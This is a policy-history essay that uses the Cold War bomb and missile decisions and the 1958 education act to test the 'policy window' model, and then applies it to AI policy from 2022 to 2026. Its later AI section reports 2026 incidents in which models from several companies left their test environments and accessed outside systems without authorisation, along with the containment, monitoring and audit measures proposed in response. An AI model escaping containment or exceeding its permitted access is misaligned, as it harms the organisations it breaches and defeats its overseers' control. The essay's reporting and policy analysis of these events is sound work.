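Eisenhower was reluctant because engineers were still testing the missiles. Cutler said at the April meeting that no intermediate-range missile or ICBM had yet made a completely successful test flight. The president expected better models within a few years and warned that by about 1960 the government might have to scrap some of the first ones. James Killian, his science adviser, agreed that the second generation was the key question, although he had served on the panel's advisory group. Killian wanted a study of the right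 mix of bombers and missiles before anyone settled the totals. Dulles went further and asked whether any group in the government ever considered how much was enough.

The panel's proposals for running the Pentagon also had some success. McElroy's consultants on reorganisation included Foster and Robert Lovett, both from the panel. In March 1958 their group proposed a direct line of command from the president through the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs to the fighting forces, and much more authority for the Secretary over the services and their research. Eisenhower had wanted such changes too, and Congress passed a reorganisation law that summer. On small wars, the Pentagon offered only a plan for another study.

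### What came under Kennedy

John Kennedy campaigned in 1960 partly on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. Several people from the panel joined his government. Paul Nitze became an assistant secretary of defense, Jerome Wiesner became the president's science adviser, and Foster took charge of a new arms control agency. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze had prepared for this by attaching himself to the Democrats from 1954 onwards, since Eisenhower and Dulles would clearly never give him a full-time post.

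In 1961 Kennedy put half of SAC's bombers on alert, sped up the missile submarines, expanded the capacity to build Minuteman, a new solid-fuel ICBM, and strengthened the forces for small wars. The United States passed 600 ICBMs around the end of 1963, months after the panel's target date, and eventually built 41 missile submarines, more than twice what the panel had asked for. But by then Minuteman had replaced the missiles the panel had in mind, and Eisenhower's administration had started both the Minuteman and submarine programs.

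Kennedy also revived the shelter programme on a small scale. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, he asked Congress for $207 million, mostly to find, mark and stock shelter space in existing buildings. This was less than 1 percent of the $25 billion the panel had proposed. His plan was closer to Dulles's suggestion in March 1958 that the country start by improving the basements it already had.

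### The missile gap

The panel had warned about Soviet ICBMs, and an intelligence estimate of December 1957 projected that the Soviet Union would have up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959, 100 about a year after the first ones, and 500 within two or three years. In September 1961, after a year of satellite photography, American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably had only about four ICBMs ready for use. The R-7, which had launched Sputnik, was too large and clumsy to deploy widely, and its successors were not ready.

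An early hint came at the NSC meeting that turned down the shelter programme, when Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, reported that the Soviet Union had not tested an ICBM since early September. Eisenhower, "shooting from the hip", guessed that Soviet engineers were having trouble, because in his experience testing increased as a weapon came closer to service. Strauss suggested that they might be satisfied with their results. Eisenhower was right, but a four-month pause could not settle the matter, and it would have been rash to plan on his guess.

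The error mattered least for the bomber alert, which Soviet bombers were reason enough to have and which was fairly cheap and easy to reverse. It mattered more for missiles. Quarles put the price of a Titan ICBM at $1 million to $2 million and the cost of a protected base at $5 million per missile, so the 470 missiles needed to go from 130 ICBMs to 600 would have cost roughly $3 billion if all had been Titans. The Air Force retired its Atlas missiles and the first model of Titan by 1965, so Eisenhower probably saved most of that money by waiting.

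Eisenhower approved 180 intermediate-range missiles. The United States deployed 105 of them in Britain, Italy and Turkey and withdrew them all by 1963. They were vulnerable, as RAND had warned before the panel met, and those in Turkey became part of the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis. The panel does not deserve blame for all 105, because the Pentagon had planned most of them without its advice.

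The larger cost came after 1961, when Kennedy's government kept expanding the missile force although it knew there was no missile gap. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He defended the original decision by arguing that officials had to allow for what the Soviet Union might build. That argument is reasonable for a year or two, but it does not explain why the programme stayed so large once photographs were arriving regularly. By then factories, the armed services and members of Congress depended on it.

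### How much influence the panel had

Halperin and the historian David Snead differ on how important the panel was. Halperin, writing as Eisenhower's term was ending, compares the report with NSC 68. Sputnik did not lead Eisenhower to raise the defence budget substantially, but Halperin thinks that if it had, the report might have guided the buildup, as NSC 68 did after the Korean War began. He also notes that the Joint Chiefs and the NSC had often discussed most of the panel's main ideas before it reported, but he credits the panel with some of the changes in the 1958 reorganisation.

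*Eisenhower and the Gaither Report* (Snead, 1997), a dissertation that became a book in 1999, gives the panel more weight. Snead argues that the panel helped shape changes in Eisenhower's policies and later in Kennedy's, and that Eisenhower judged its findings by a consistent set of values through an established system. But he thinks the panel's members relied as much on what they already believed as on the evidence they examined.

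The NSC minutes, which Halperin could not see, support Snead on several details. Departments had to answer the panel point by point for months, and at least one missile programme grew because of its figures. The minutes also support Halperin on total spending, since Eisenhower never came near the $44 billion programme. An official history published by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2000) credits his administration with meeting the danger of a missile gap without massive spending. Kennedy's presidency is harder to fit to either account. Nitze and Wiesner brought the panel's ideas into office with them, but Nitze had held many of his since 1950, and Kennedy had campaigned on a missile gap that other Democrats had been attacking for years.

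## Did having a plan ready decide the outcome?

Eisenhower's officials had detailed plans for fallout shelters before Sputnik, but he rejected the plans. Truman approved work on the Super when nobody knew how to build one. So a finished plan was neither necessary nor enough to win approval. It might still have improved an advocate's chances, sped up a decision, or determined how the government spent the money.

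The table lists eight weapons and defence plans alongside a civilian law, the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which gave federal money to schools and students in the name of competing with the Soviet Union. Unless noted otherwise, delays run from the Soviet test of August 1949 or the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 to official approval.

| Plan | Written | Costed? | Sponsor | Outcome | Delay |
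|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fissile material | May to June 1949 | Yes, about $300 million | Louis Johnson and the Joint Chiefs | Approved October 1949 | 7 weeks |
| The Super | Studied from 1942, no workable design until 1951 | Guesses only | Strauss, McMahon, then the Joint Chiefs | Study approved January 1950, full effort in March | 5 months |
| Lawrence's reactors | October 1949 | No reliable figure | McMahon | AEC had similar reactors built elsewhere | Over 4 years to first start-up |
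| Fermi and Rabi's pledge | October 1949 | Little to cost | None | Nobody followed it up | Never adopted |
| NSC 68 | February to April 1950 | Left out on purpose | Acheson | Approved September 1950 | 13 months, or 3 from the Korean invasion |
| Universal military service | Training plan 1945, service plan 1950 | Yes, for training | Marshall, Vinson, the Committee on the Present Danger | House sent training back to committee in March 1952 | Never adopted |
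| Gaither missile measures | By November 1957 | Yes, by year | The Pentagon, for part | Partly approved April 1958 | Nearly 7 months |
| Gaither shelters | December 1956 to November 1957 | Yes, about $25 billion | Hoegh | Refused January 1958 | Small version in 1961 |
| National Defense Education Act | November 1957 to January 1958, from older parts | Yes, in the bill | Hill and Elliott | Law in September 1958 | 11 months |

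### The education bills that died in the House

In the Senate Historical Office's interview *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, recalled how the act had begun a quarter of a century earlier. Senators had been trying since the late 1940s to get federal money for local schools. The teachers' lobby mainly wanted new buildings for the children of the baby boom and better pay for teachers. The Senate sometimes passed school aid bills by two to one, but they then died in the House. According to a Senate history page quoted by STS Infrastructures, this happened in three Congresses in a row.

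McClure blamed the Chamber of Commerce, whose three Rs, he said, were "Reds, race, and religion". Opponents would warn of federal control over what children learned, or ask whether Catholic schools would get a share. Sometimes someone would provoke Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, into offering an amendment against discrimination, and the bill would die. Carl Elliott of Alabama, who chaired the House subcommittee on education, had grown up on a poor tenant farm and gone to Congress to create college scholarships, according to WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. His bills met the same trouble and kept stalling, though he did not support integrating schools at the time.

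Elliott's aide Mary Jolley recalled that they were holding education hearings, she thought in South Dakota, when they heard about Sputnik. Elliott said they had better get home quickly because this was their chance. McClure wrote a memorandum to his own chairman, Senator Lister Hill of Alabama, and persuaded the man who handled Hill's messages to put it on top of the pile for Hill's return from Europe. The Senate page dates the memorandum to the day of the launch. That seems early, since McClure remembered that the staff were only three or four weeks into the resulting work in mid-December.

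The idea of tying education to defence was old. McClure had written to senators about it in earlier years, and the committee had touched on Soviet science in its hearings, but there was no bill. Hill's staff had to ask scientists, engineers and language teachers what the country needed, and then drafted the essentials with Elliott at a meeting in Montgomery, Alabama. They had a bill by January. Executive branch officials heard about these conversations, talked to the same people, and produced a similar bill.

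On 28 January, Senator Alexander Smith of New Jersey introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 3163 A Bill* (1958), apparently the administration's version. Its stated purpose was "to encourage and assist in the expansion and improvement of educational programs". The final act's full title repeats this phrase after a new opening about strengthening the national defence. This supports McClure's recollection that the two sides blended their bills.

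McClure said he invented the short title because nobody could attack it, though he thought it was awful. But the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says Hill and Elliott renamed the bill, after McClure suggested that they promote it as a defence measure. McClure also chose witnesses whom opponents would find hard to dismiss. Edward Teller and Lee DuBridge, who had disagreed about the Super, both testified, and McClure recalled using Teller and the hydrogen bomb to silence anyone who mentioned socialism.

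Elliott still had to give up his scholarships. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 13247 (Report No. 2157) A Bill* (1958) included them in Title II and prohibited federal control of education in a section near the front, but the House would accept only loans. McClure called this a clever ploy, in which Elliott let opponents defeat the scholarships so that they would overlook everything else. Scholarships were the reason Elliott had gone into politics, so their defeat was probably a real loss that he put to good use. The House passed the bill by 266 votes to 108 and the Senate by 62 to 26, and Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1958.

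One provision needed almost no preparation. As the Senate committee was finishing its work, a Republican staff member who wanted to impress Senator Barry Goldwater suggested a loyalty oath for professors who received money. Hill agreed, expecting to remove it later, but the House liked it and it became law, which infuriated universities.

Hill and Elliott had an argument, allies and long experience of how such bills fail, but they wrote the bill after the shock. It paid for science equipment, student loans and guidance counsellors, among other things. It left out the general school construction and teachers' salaries that the lobbies had been pressing for, although those proposals had the most years of work behind them. Congress did not pass broad federal aid to schools until 1965.

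The act also had more support in the White House than the story of two determined Alabamians suggests. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* argues that Eisenhower's officials were working on the shortage of trained people before Sputnik. The Eisenhower Library's *US Presidents Committee on Scientists and Engineers* lists a committee meeting in June 1957 and another on 4 October, the day of the launch.

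### Readiness, access and fit

The expansion of fissile production, universal training and the shelters all had a written plan, a price and serious critics before the shocks that might have led to their adoption, but only the fissile plan won. The Super, NSC 68, the education act and a version of Lawrence's reactors all won without passing the full test of readiness. Nine plans picked for being interesting can't support a correlation, but it is hard to conclude from them that readiness decided which plans won.

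Readiness explains speed better than it explains the outcome. Of the plans that won, the fissile plan was the most finished, and it took seven weeks, partly because Truman had ordered a review before the test. The education act took eleven months, but only two or three of those were spent on drafting. It also had to pass both houses of Congress, so it would be unfair to compare it directly with a paper that needed only the president's signature.

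Access to the president seems to have been necessary but not sufficient. Each weapons plan that won presidential approval had an advocate who could bring it to the president. According to Bundy in The New York Review of Books, there is no evidence that even Acheson studied Fermi and Rabi's pledge, let alone Truman. But plenty of people with access lost. Hoegh argued for shelters in front of Eisenhower, and Acheson could see Truman whenever he liked while NSC 68 made no progress that spring. Lilienthal was in the room when Truman decided against him on the Super.

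The third explanation is that presidents approved what they already wanted. There is an obvious danger of arguing in a circle here, because one can always infer what a president wanted from what he approved. The fair way to test it is to use only what he said or did beforehand:

- Truman encouraged Strauss in October 1949, before he had any formal advice on the Super.
- He was still promising to hold down defence spending shortly before the Korean War, and NSC 68 waited.
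- Eisenhower ranked shelters low when Gaither first briefed him, and was much more interested in the power to retaliate.

In these cases, the president's earlier leanings predict the outcome better than whether a plan was ready. The fissile plan is less clear, since Truman's questions in July 1949 could have led him either way. Universal training does not fit this pattern at all, because Truman asked Congress for it in 1945 and the House refused. The outcome depended on whether a plan suited whoever had the power to stop it, which for the education bills had long been the House.

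A shock can also change what a president wants, as the Korean War and then the Chinese offensive did with Truman. Sputnik hardly changed what Eisenhower wanted, which is much of the reason the Gaither panel got a smaller share of what it asked for than Nitze's group did, despite far better staff work.

### How Truman decided "without actually choosing"

In the 1950s, Warner Schilling, a political scientist at Columbia, interviewed nearly all the participants in the hydrogen bomb decision. In a 1961 article subtitled *How to Decide Without Actually Choosing*, he argued that Truman took the course that closed off the fewest later options. Truman authorised research but did not commit himself to production, and he ordered a review of strategy without waiting for its findings. Schilling thought that American politics often works like this, because officials who share power can avoid a fight by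 putting off the choice that divides them.

The Joint Chiefs had asked only for a study, which helps explain why such an unready plan could be approved. The drawback was that nobody first settled what the weapon was for. Bundy says that Truman did not read the analysis that came with the committee's recommendations.

Nitze tried something similar with NSC 68 by asking Truman to reaffirm an existing policy, but he got very little until the Korean War, so a small request doesn't guarantee success. A small decision also doesn't always lead to a large one. Truman's study of the Super became an all-out programme within about six weeks, whereas Eisenhower accepted the idea of fallout shelters and paid for research and prototypes, but went no further. The Joint Chiefs were pressing for the next step on the Super, while Hoegh had few influential allies in his push for shelters.

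Restraint could have taken this form too. An offer to ban tests of the Super while allowing research would have left Truman free to build it if Moscow refused or cheated. The GAC majority instead asked for an unqualified commitment never to build it, which would have closed off more options than any other proposal before him. Bundy suspects that Oppenheimer moved to this position partly out of disgust with the lobbying by Lawrence, Teller and Strauss. Distrust of Strauss seems to have had a similar effect on Lilienthal, who did not look for a middle course.

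### Rivalry between organisations

Schilling never finished his book on the decision. Ken Young, a British scholar of public policy, completed it using Schilling's interviews with more than sixty people. *Super Bomb* (Young and Schilling 2019) attributes the conflict to the separate interests of the AEC, Los Alamos, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House. It treats the fight over the Super as in many ways a proxy for a dispute about whether bombing cities was moral or effective and how much the country should rely on SAC.

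That would explain why the opponents did not give up after January 1950. Young and Schilling show that their resistance moved to tactical nuclear weapons, the air defence of North America and other questions. Bundy adds that the Air Force detested both of Oppenheimer's causes because they competed for money and fissile material. The book's final chapter, *Conclusions*, stresses how strongly Air Force leaders felt they had to outwit the scientists to protect their doctrine.

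The same approach works fairly well for some later cases. The Pentagon's compromise with the Gaither panel on intermediate-range missiles, for example, looks more like the result of bargaining than of analysis. Shelters belonged to a civil defence agency that had nothing like the Pentagon's power, and building them would have used money that other departments wanted.

But organisational interests change slowly. The Air Force had the same stake in strategic bombing in July 1949 as in October, yet in July it was not asking for a Super. It began asking because of the Soviet test and because advocates went to the Pentagon and explained what the weapon might do. Rivalry also explains who supported each plan better than it explains why Truman, who seems to have needed little persuading, agreed with one side.

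### The cases nobody studies

Most histories of policy windows start with a decision and work backwards. This approach nearly always turns up someone who had been waiting with a plan, partly because a government can't adopt a law or a weapons programme until someone has written it down. It leaves out people whose plans were never adopted.

Studying only the plans that succeeded can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, when a shock comes, 100 advocates have finished plans and 20 others start writing theirs. The government adopts 9 of the finished plans and 3 of the improvised ones, so the success rate is 9 percent for finished plans and 15 percent for improvised ones. A historian who studies only the 12 successes will find that three-quarters of them were ready in advance, and may wrongly conclude that preparation helps.

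Including failed plans, such as the shelters and universal training, helps, but only those important enough to leave records can be included. Shocks that changed little are also missing. In August 1953, for instance, the Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel, but American defence spending kept falling after the Korean War. A proper test would list alarming events and the plans in circulation before each one, then count how many of those plans were adopted. Nobody seems to have done this for nuclear weapons.

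Paul Cairney and Michael Jones reviewed how scholars use Kingdon's model in 2016 and found a related weakness. They concluded that many studies borrow its vocabulary to describe one case but engage only superficially with the theory or with other research on policymaking. The terms are easy to apply, which helps make the model popular, but a researcher can call almost anything a window or an entrepreneur after the fact. In a companion review of more than 300 articles, Jones and several colleagues found that researchers did not define the main concepts consistently. If researchers can disagree about whether a window was open in the spring of 1950, NSC 68's poor reception that spring can't count for or against the model.

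Kingdon's work answers some of these objections. His model requires a problem and a favourable political situation as well as a finished proposal, so Eisenhower's rejection of shelters is consistent with it. He also followed issues that failed, including national health insurance in the 1970s, so he did not look only at successes. The improvised plans also drew on earlier work. Lawrence had a Canadian reactor to copy, Nitze had been arguing for much of NSC 68 before he got the assignment, and McClure had made the case about Soviet education years earlier.

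I find that last argument persuasive as a description of how people work under pressure, but it makes the model harder to test.

If any earlier memo or foreign example counts as preparation, every winner will count as prepared. A stricter version of the claim would predict that the more work went into a plan, the more of its content was adopted. The fissile plan fits that prediction well, but the education act does not.

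### Plans to build and plans to restrain

Every plan in the table that a president or Congress adopted involved building or buying something. The table's one plan for restraint failed, and so did others raised around the same time. After Truman's announcement, Hans Bethe led twelve physicists in a public appeal for a policy of not using the hydrogen bomb first. Even Nitze thought in early 1950 that the State Department should probably press the case for it. According to Bundy, nobody proposed the policy to Truman, and the idea faded as the military insisted that it needed usable nuclear superiority.

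Most of these plans for restraint were also unready, so their failure alone does not show that restraint was at a disadvantage. Two better-prepared plans are more informative. The United Nations plan for international control had years of expert work behind it but could not win Soviet agreement. The 1952 proposal to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test had a written case and a means of verification, but it never reached Truman. Being ready to build did not guarantee success either, as Hoegh found, but some poorly prepared plans for building were adopted and none for restraint were.

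A rival's success probably does favour building over restraint, for reasons that have little to do with who has a plan ready. Truman could order a weapon on his own, while a joint pledge not to build it needed Stalin's agreement. Building also gave laboratories and armed services work to do and a reason to lobby. A decision to hold back, moreover, has to be renewed repeatedly. If a government had an 80 percent chance of renewing it each year, the policy would last five years only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The Super's advocates needed one clear decision, after which the programme kept itself going.

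Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, which further weakened the position of those who opposed building it. Once he heard that they could, restraint looked like falling behind. Fermi and Rabi's pledge, policed by test detection, was the beginning of an answer to that concern. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he was shown, and that the failure lay in never exploring this third one. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have accepted it, and what is known of the Soviet programme gives no sign of hesitation.

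Agreements to hold back did come later. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, relying on detection from a distance much as Fermi and Rabi had suggested. Less than a year earlier, the Cuban missile crisis had made the American and Soviet governments fear the same danger. The shocks of 1949 and 1957, by contrast, were Soviet successes that frightened mainly the United States.

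## AI policy proposals and the openings of 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, AI policy has had three openings worth comparing to the shocks of 1949 and 1957. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months politicians in many countries were talking about AI. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, reportedly at a much lower cost. Between June and October 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their models had entered computer systems without permission.

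Washington had few concrete proposals for AI safety rules before ChatGPT. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 federal strategy documents published between 2016 and 2020. He found a surprising amount about ethics, but most of the concrete recommendations were traditional, such as more research and more trained workers. Schiff suggests that ideas about ethics often stalled because nobody had a technically feasible way to carry them out, or because they clashed with prevailing values. Technical feasibility and fit with prevailing values are two of Kingdon's criteria for which ideas survive.

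### The attention after ChatGPT

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged that the opening after ChatGPT was too small for what safety advocates tried to do with it. They did best in Europe. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, so legislators already had a long text, and the advocates mainly had to get general-purpose models added to it. They succeeded, but Leicht thinks this hurt them, because to save the whole bill at the last minute they had to ally with a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties.

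US President Joe Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required some companies to share information about their models with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was being used in a high-risk setting. The bill fails the first condition of readiness because it came more than a year after ChatGPT, but its lateness does not seem to have caused the veto.

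Leicht's explanation is that the advocates were trying to regulate technology that did not exist yet. Such rules create paperwork immediately, while the disasters they are meant to prevent would come years later. Advocates also had to describe those disasters vividly to get a hearing. Some officials concluded that AI would very soon help people make pathogens, and the advocates lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the danger was still limited. The fight over SB 1047 also left behind an organised opposition, which Leicht expected to be more effective the next time.

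He thought they should have put more effort into government institutes that test AI models. Britain's institute largely kept its support through a change of government. Leicht recognised that the American one was more exposed because it was tied to Biden's order, and the Trump administration did narrow its mission. But it survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and one of the bills in Congress in December 2026 would give it sweeping powers.

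Leicht was writing after SB 1047 failed but too early to see its successor. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed it that September. This looks like ordinary softening up, in which a sponsor loses, listens to the critics and returns with a narrower bill. SB 53's passage is some evidence against the idea that the first attempt only used up goodwill, though a more modest bill in 2024 might have passed sooner.

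Leicht also concedes that his advice to wait assumes AI will become dangerous gradually, with warnings along the way. The incidents of 2026 were roughly the kind of warning he had in mind.

### DeepSeek and the plans for faster development

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within a week the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and on 27 January American technology shares fell sharply. The comparison is fair in one respect, because both times a rival's success made Americans worry about losing a race. That worry helps people who want to go faster.

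Judging by the dates, DeepSeek probably had little to do with most of the policy that followed. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order. Trump repealed it on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the stock market fell. Three days after the repeal, he told his officials to write a plan for American leadership in AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the documents that came out of this policy: the AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order on a national framework in December 2025, and recommendations to Congress in March 2026. Their common theme was removing obstacles to AI development, including burdensome regulation.

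The advocates of speed already had a promise, a list of things to abolish and a president who agreed with them when DeepSeek gave them a better argument. The Soviet bomb had similarly given the armed forces a better argument for plants they had already requested. Abolishing an order also takes less preparation than replacing it, because a president can revoke it in a sentence without deciding which agency does what.

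The advocates of speed did worse when they needed Congress. House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill in May 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. States kept passing AI laws. Like the supporters of universal military training, the advocates had a finished plan and a friendly president but not enough votes.

### What existed before the incidents of 2026

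The 2026 opening began when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that this moved her to support a federal AI bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Republican Jay Obernolte had been trying for months to find a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state AI laws. He had the beginnings of a proposal, and the Mythos announcement helped him find a partner.

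The two published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. The 269-page draft covered topics from AI education to catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) calls it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it.

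Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the part on the most advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with four other members from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the website LessWrong, points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. The printed text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) is time-stamped the morning of 22 July.

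Most of the incidents came to light after that. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed cases in which their models had gone beyond their test environments. By late August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models because of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that he was pushing for a committee session in September. This is close to what Kingdon would predict, since Subramanyam had a new problem and tried to attach it to a bill already in circulation.

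The main texts of 2026 compare as follows:

| Text | First version | Main provisions | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Early 2025 | Standards and a register for AI auditors | Law since 9 September |
| Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity | By May 2026 | Voluntary early access to models for the government | In force since 2 June |
| FRONTIER Act | June 2026, inside a larger draft | Audits, incident reports, risk assessments | Revised, not passed |
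| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits | First deadlines on 31 December |
| MONITOR Act | By December 2026 | A licence before a model's release | Introduced, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | By December 2026 | Government testers inside companies, power to block a release | Discussion draft |

### OpenAI's statement of 9 September

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, used Kingdon's metaphor in the title of his statement *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He argued that policymakers had limited time to put safeguards in place before AI outpaced the institutions responsible for it. He asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned, with common tests, independent assessments and clear rules for reporting incidents. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should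 slow or stop, even if that meant less progress in capabilities.

He announced OpenAI's support for four California bills:

- SB 813, on designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405, on registering AI auditors and keeping them independent.
- SB 1119, on protecting children and teenagers who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, to make it harder to build a biological weapon with AI's help.

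All four bills had already passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom, who signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that same day. OpenAI's endorsement therefore came too late to shape the bills or win votes for them, although it may have made signing easier for Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047. The next day, he signed a package of child-safety laws that covered AI chatbots, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

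OpenAI, the largest AI company in California, had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but now supported the auditing bills. Lehane wrote that the company had not endorsed some of the bills before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Leicht had expected SB 1047's opponents to come back stronger, and some did. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued that the auditing bills would create rules specific to California while national and international standards were still taking shape.

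The statement deserves a little less weight because endorsing a bill after it has passed is easier than endorsing it in committee, and because Lehane said OpenAI would prefer independent assessments to be a federal matter. He also wanted the strictest rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Those rules would cover OpenAI, so his position isn't obviously self-serving, and Obernolte's bill took the same approach.

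The new auditing laws are also slow to take effect. AB 1405 gives California until 1 January 2029 to set up its register, and does not bar unregistered people from doing the audits it covers until that date.

### Congress runs out of time

A week after Lehane declared the window open, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described Congress's chance to act before the November elections as "essentially shut". The two assessments were based on different legislative calendars. California's legislators had finished their work for the year, while Congress had a few weeks left and no bill that both parties could support.

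By mid-September House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy of Louisiana was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders to hold a vote on Hawley's safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no timetable for a vote on any of them. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Those talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

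Kingdon's account allows for this, because a window can close when no single alternative emerges. Even a bill that both chambers liked might have been vetoed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump still opposed regulation.

Members of Congress kept writing bills anyway, and the bills became much stronger. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the June draft would have done so for three years.

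The two strongest bills appeared about six months after the first disclosures, while politicians were still paying attention, which counts against the claim that a policy window leaves no time for drafting. But neither bill had passed, and their sponsors may have missed the best moment because of the delay. Trump would also have been an obstacle to a bill drafted faster.

### The White House's voluntary accord

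On the day the press reported that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump signed a two-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee this work. They also agreed to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects that promise to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

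The accord created no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

Its measures were already familiar to people who worked on AI policy. Audits and internal controls had been in state bills and the FRONTIER Act for months or years. A president opposed to regulation could accept only part of those proposals, and that part got through in a form that needed no vote. The signatories also left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Schilling similarly described Truman's first decision on the hydrogen bomb as the course that closed off the fewest options.

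Small first steps led to more for the Super than for fallout shelters because the Joint Chiefs kept pressing. On AI, the White House did follow up, and in early December its task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company was to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it was to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing.

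### Do safety advocates lack proposals?

An advocate who had lobbied Congress with a model bill argued in 2025 that the field had plenty of ideas but too few people to promote them. The advocate estimated that researchers outnumbered advocates by at least three to one, and said many policies were "orphaned", meaning that nobody was taking them to officials who could adopt them. In one of eleven examples, researchers had proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise to share any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. They had suggested brackets like an income tax's, but nobody had written the clause that a company would put in its charter. Others wanted the government to promise not to prosecute AI companies under antitrust law for agreeing on safety standards, but nobody had drafted the letter for an official to sign. Supporters of compulsory insurance had not settled how much insurance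 a developer should carry.

The best evidence for this argument is a problem the lobbyists found by drafting, which a researcher could have missed through years of reading about AI risk. Congressional staff kept asking which department would run their proposed office. The lobbyists had considered the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but its employees told them that it did not regulate anyone and did not want to. They settled on a new office in the Commerce Department, and all three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared put their regulator there.

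One reader objected that there should be more ideas than drafts, because many ideas look worse on inspection, and thought that only about three of the eleven were clearly good. The reply was that having many ideas did no harm, but that people were spending far more time proposing them than choosing a few and writing them up. That seems right, although the three-to-one ratio doesn't prove it, because nobody knows the best ratio and one good drafter may be worth several mediocre ones.

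In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, Gab Sherman (2026) argues that AI policy proposals exist but "the positioning is what is missing", meaning relationships with the staff and officials who decide what goes into a law. Several research organisations have already produced congressional testimony, analysis and draft legislative frameworks.

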